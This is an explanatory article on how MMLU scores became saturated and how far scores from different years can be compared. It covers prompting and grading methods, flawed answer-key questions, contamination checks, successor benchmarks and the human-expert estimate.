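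MMLU has 14,079 test questions, and the square root of that is about 119. Suppose the best of five models scores 92.3%, as o1 did, and the fifth scores 90.2%, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The standard error is then √(0.1595/119), or 3.7 points. Dividing the 2.1-point gap by 3.7 gives *R* = 0.57, so *S* = exp(−0.33) = 0.72. With these scores, MMLU barely qualifies as highly saturated.

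Dividing by the square root of *n* is unusual. The textbook formula divides by *n* itself, which for MMLU gives a standard error of only 0.34 points. *R* rises to about 6 and *S* falls to practically zero, so the same five models would count as easy to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. When they switched to *n*, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same category.

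The conclusion for MMLU therefore depends mostly on that choice. The larger error overestimates sampling noise, but it may be a fair allowance for everything else that moves a score by a point or two, such as the wording of the prompt. By that standard, a two-point lead on MMLU means little.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older tests tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was weak. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the tests were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula calculates saturation. Six of the 60 are MMLU or tests derived from it.

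### The successors

Developers had largely stopped using the English MMLU by mid-2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it reported 88.8% on MMMLU, a set of MMLU questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages for OpenAI. The translated questions test how well a model's knowledge carries over to languages such as Swahili and Bengali, but they are no harder than the originals. Google reported 91.8% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so MMMLU scores were already approaching the same ceiling as scores on the English test.

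MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU released in 2024, has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, so guessing gets little more than 10% right. Its makers removed many easy questions and added ones that need more reasoning. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 72.6%, about 16 points below its MMLU score. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was reporting 84.0% for its reasoning model R1.

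Humanity's Last Exam, on which Hendrycks also worked, departed further from MMLU. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organizers kept only those that leading models failed. The best models scored below 10% when the exam was released in January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without outside tools that November. Akhtar and colleagues found a gap of 11.4 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models and calculated a saturation index of 0.22.

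Writing and checking harder questions is slow, and models may master them faster than people can write new ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to get more information from old questions instead. It collected models' full written solutions to questions that the best earlier models had all answered correctly, and discarded any wrong solutions. A language model then compared the remaining solutions in pairs and judged which came from the more capable model.

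These judgments predicted the models' performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was less reliable for new kinds of models. When calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. It also requires solutions to compare, and GPT-3 answered each question in the original MMLU test with only a letter.

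## How far scores from different years can be compared

GPT-3's 43.9% can be compared with a later model's 90% only if both models took the test in the same way, the answer key is correct, and neither model had seen the answers beforehand. The claim that the later model outperformed human experts also requires a reliable score for the experts.

### The test method

Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with direct answers and 90.04% with written reasoning and repeated sampling. In the second method, which Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise, the program uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions.

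In Google's breakdown, written reasoning by itself raised the score only from 84.0% for direct answers to 85.0% for a vote among 32 reasoned answers. Another five points came from deciding when to ignore the reasoning. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent test of the smaller Gemini Pro and its rivals, found that written reasoning sometimes lowered MMLU scores, probably because most of the questions test recall.

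Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%, which was a five-example score. Mai and Liang objected in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the comparison was not controlled. When both models were given five examples and answered directly, GPT-4 scored 2.7 points higher than Gemini Ultra.

In 2024 Mai and Liang retested 25 models with HELM, Stanford's evaluation program, using the same five examples per subject and prompts as similar as the models allowed. The resulting scores differed from those the developers had reported by up to 5.0 points. All eight models available only through an API scored lower than reported, by 3.1 points on average, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of 86.4%. Of the 17 downloadable models, 16 came within two points of the reported score, and most of them did slightly better.

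The companies' higher scores may reflect differences in testing rather than inflated results. HELM counts only the letter a model writes, and Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give a single letter. OpenAI and Google had also tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't use. With five examples in the prompt, Gemini Pro scored 71.8% in Google's results, 70.0% in HELM's and 65.2% in the independent test.

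The choice of software can matter much more than that. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs on the same models. The original MMLU program compares only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM lets the model produce any token and gives credit only if it produces the right letter. EleutherAI's program, in the version tested, compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

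| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

EleutherAI's program scored the strongest model 15 points lower than the original program did, but scored the two weakest 7 to 10 points higher. A model that scores at chance when graded on answer letters may therefore still have learned some of the answers. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original, but scores from the old version can't be compared with GPT-3's 43.9%.

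#### Was 43.9% too low for GPT-3?

Later tables often seem to copy the 43.9% rather than report a new measurement. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of the same name, lists GPT-3's subject scores in whole and half points, which suggests they were read off a chart. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) puts the score in a table with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on the grounds that MMLU allows "consistent comparison over time".

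*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an independent score of 71% for GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, with five examples, compared with OpenAI's 70%. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 63%, a drop of eight points, compared with six for GPT-3.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) retested the original GPT-3, but on other multiple-choice tests. On one question, GPT-3 chose option A when A was pizza and the last option was French beans, and it chose A again when the researchers swapped the two foods.

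On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% when it had to pick a letter. It scored 57.4% when Robinson and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, adjusted for how likely each text was regardless of the question. On two other tests the gap was six or seven points. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on Python code, scored 83.0% on OpenBookQA when picking letters and 65.6% when answer texts were compared. Codex probably learned little science from Python files, so most of its 42-point lead over GPT-3 at picking letters probably came from skill with the format.

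GPT-3's score of 43.9% may therefore understate its knowledge. The gaps on the three tests average about 10 points. But LLaMA-13B, which scored close to GPT-3 on MMLU, scored nine points lower when EleutherAI's program used full answers, so the correction for GPT-3 could also be zero or negative.

### The answer key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts among the paper's authors checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects. They judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key marked that option. They looked for the original source where they could.

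"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed, with each subject weighted by its number of questions. Because the samples are small, the true figure could be about a percentage point higher or lower.

Virology was the worst subject, with 57 flawed questions out of 100, including 33 with a wrong answer in the key. One answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Logical fallacies had 26 flawed questions and college chemistry had 25. In some chemistry questions, part of the question appeared as option A, and option D was missing.

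Errors in professional law affect the overall score more than errors in any of these subjects. Its error rate was 18%, but it has 1,534 questions, so about 276 of them are probably flawed, or roughly 30% of all the flawed questions in MMLU. Virology has only 166 questions, of which about 95 are flawed.

#### The highest possible score

A model that knew everything would still get some flawed questions right. Gema and colleagues break the 6.49% down by type:

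- In 1.42% of questions the key marks a wrong option, and a perfect model loses all of these.
- In 0.62% no option is right, so the model can only guess.
- In 1.54% more than one option is right, and the model might pick the marked one about half the time.
- In 2.91% the question or the options are unclear.

The maximum MMLU score is about 97.3% if a model always works out what the unclear questions mean, or about 95.2% if it has to guess on them. The best published score in 2024, o1's 92.3%, was three to five points lower.

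#### Why errors matter more near 90%

If every model matches the answer key on a quarter of the flawed questions, each model loses about 4.9 points on them. That would be only about 9% of GPT-3's misses, since it missed 56.1% of the test, but almost half the misses of a later model that scores 90%. On sound questions alone, GPT-3 would have scored 45.2% and the later model 94.5%, a rise about three points larger than on the full test.

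All models face the same flawed questions in MMLU, so these could produce a five-point gap between two models only if one matched the answer key on nearly all of them and the other on almost none. Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *KAIO* that above 80%, a difference such as 85% against 90% probably reflects flaws in the test more than ability, but for MMLU this goes too far.

Small gaps and rankings are less safe to compare. When Gema and colleagues removed the flawed virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first. Their table also needs some caution, because it shows GPT-4 falling from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, a drop too large to result from removing 17 flawed questions out of 100.

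Newer tests can have worse answer keys than MMLU. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of three physics tests made from public sources. The auditors examined 152 cases and found the test or the grading program at fault in 148 of them and the model at fault in four. Corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%.

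### Contamination

If GPT-3 had memorized MMLU questions from its training text, the wording of those questions should have been very easy for it to predict. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* therefore tested whether GPT-3 did better on subjects whose questions it predicted more easily. It tended to do worse on those subjects, with a correlation between predictability and accuracy of −0.56 when the prompt included solved examples and −0.43 when it did not.

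"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, notes that most of the questions came from PDFs or websites that put questions and answers on separate pages, so even if GPT-3 had read a question in training, the right answer was usually not next to it.

The check is coarse because it compares averages for whole subjects. A few dozen memorized questions would hardly change an average, and questions that all follow one template have predictable wording even when they are hard. The dates are better evidence, because GPT-3 is older than MMLU, so the finished test with its answers can't have been in its training text. Developers of later models had to find the test in their training text and filter it out.

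Google searched Gemini's training data for test material and removed what it found. It also found that brief training on related material can raise a score a lot. After a hundred extra training steps on web extracts that matched HellaSwag's training questions, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0% on HellaSwag, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face lists signs of contamination in some newer models as one reason for replacing the tests on its leaderboard.

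For MMLU itself, the evidence of memorization is harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and suggested that the models had memorized the answer key. But 11 of the 18 flawed law questions and 9 of the 13 flawed logic questions had more than one right answer, so a model could match the key on many of them without having seen it.

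#### Rewritten and fresh questions

*MMLU-SR* (2024) replaces important terms in MMLU questions with made-up words and defines each one. The table gives scores on the original test and on the version with both questions and answers altered.

| Subject | Model family | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College physics | GPT | 68.6 | 48.0 | 20.6 |
| College physics | Gemini | 71.6 | 60.8 | 10.8 |
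| College physics | Llama 3 | 55.9 | 42.2 | 13.7 |
| High school mathematics | GPT | 54.1 | 51.1 | 3.0 |
| High school mathematics | Gemini | 70.0 | 52.6 | 17.4 |
| High school mathematics | Llama 3 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 5.5 |

The average drop is about 12 points. A model that had memorized the questions would lose points, but so would a person who had to keep track of invented vocabulary. The drop therefore probably overstates the effect of memorization, at least in these two subjects.

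*None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option with one stating that none of the others is right. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 1, models' scores on clinical knowledge ranged from −0.32 to 0.62. A score well below zero means a model did worse than guessing, most likely because it avoided the new option. Such a score reflects a problem with the format and is weak evidence of memorization.

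*YourBench* (2025) compares original MMLU questions with newly generated ones on the same subjects. Qwen1 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 70.2% on the original world religions questions and 49.4% on the new ones, but its virology score was higher on the new questions, at 54.8% compared with 44.0%. The new questions may be harder in world religions and easier in virology, and the answer key is wrong for a third of the original virology questions.

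Later models also improved on questions outside MMLU, which memorizing MMLU alone would not explain. On *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.6, GPT-4o 82.5 and GPT-5 87.9. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose quickly. Much of the progress on MMLU must therefore be real, but these results don't show how many points memorization added.

### The human scores

The 89.8% figure for MMLU is an estimate, not a score anyone achieved. Hendrycks and his co-authors based it on the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the exams that MMLU's questions came from. This was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, the source of the professional medicine questions. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess.

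The 89.8% figure is for an imaginary panel with a top candidate for every subject, so an average candidate would score lower. The panel would also lose points on MMLU's flawed questions. If it scored 89.8% on the sound questions and matched the answer key on a quarter of the flawed ones, its MMLU score would be about 85.6%.

The 34.5% score was measured by testing crowd workers, who were not specialists. A doctor or lawyer answering questions in all 57 subjects alone would probably score between that figure and the estimate for experts, but neither figure can be used to work out where.

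Google called Gemini Ultra the first model to achieve "human-expert performance" on MMLU. Its score was 0.24 points above the estimate for human experts, a difference of about 34 questions out of 14,079. Roughly 900 of the test's questions are flawed. When Gemini Ultra answered directly, as GPT-3 had, it scored six points below the expert estimate.

The best later scores are a few points above 89.8%, so these details matter less for them. If 85.6% is the fairer target, GPT-4 had already passed it in March 2023 by OpenAI's own figure, though not by HELM's. The best models now appear to match the estimated marks of top exam candidates. But no study has shown experts scoring below these models on the same questions, so it is too strong to say that the models beat human experts.

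Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their definition of saturation because such scores are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. *MMMU* (2023), an exam-style test that includes images, has a score labeled "Expert (Worst)", 76.2% on 900 questions. The label at least shows that experts differ, which readers can't tell from a single figure such as 89.8%.

### How much of the rise remains

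The gain from GPT-3's 43.9% to Gemini Ultra's 90.0% is 46 points. It falls to 40 points if both models answer directly after five examples, then rises to about 43 if the flawed questions are also left out. The expert estimate doesn't affect the gain because it doesn't change any model's score.

The other two corrections are much less certain. GPT-3's trouble with answer letters may have lowered its score by up to about 10 points, and memorization may have raised the later model's by up to about 12. If both effects are that large, 21 points of the rise remain. If each is half that size, which is a rough guess, about 32 points remain, or 70% of the original rise.
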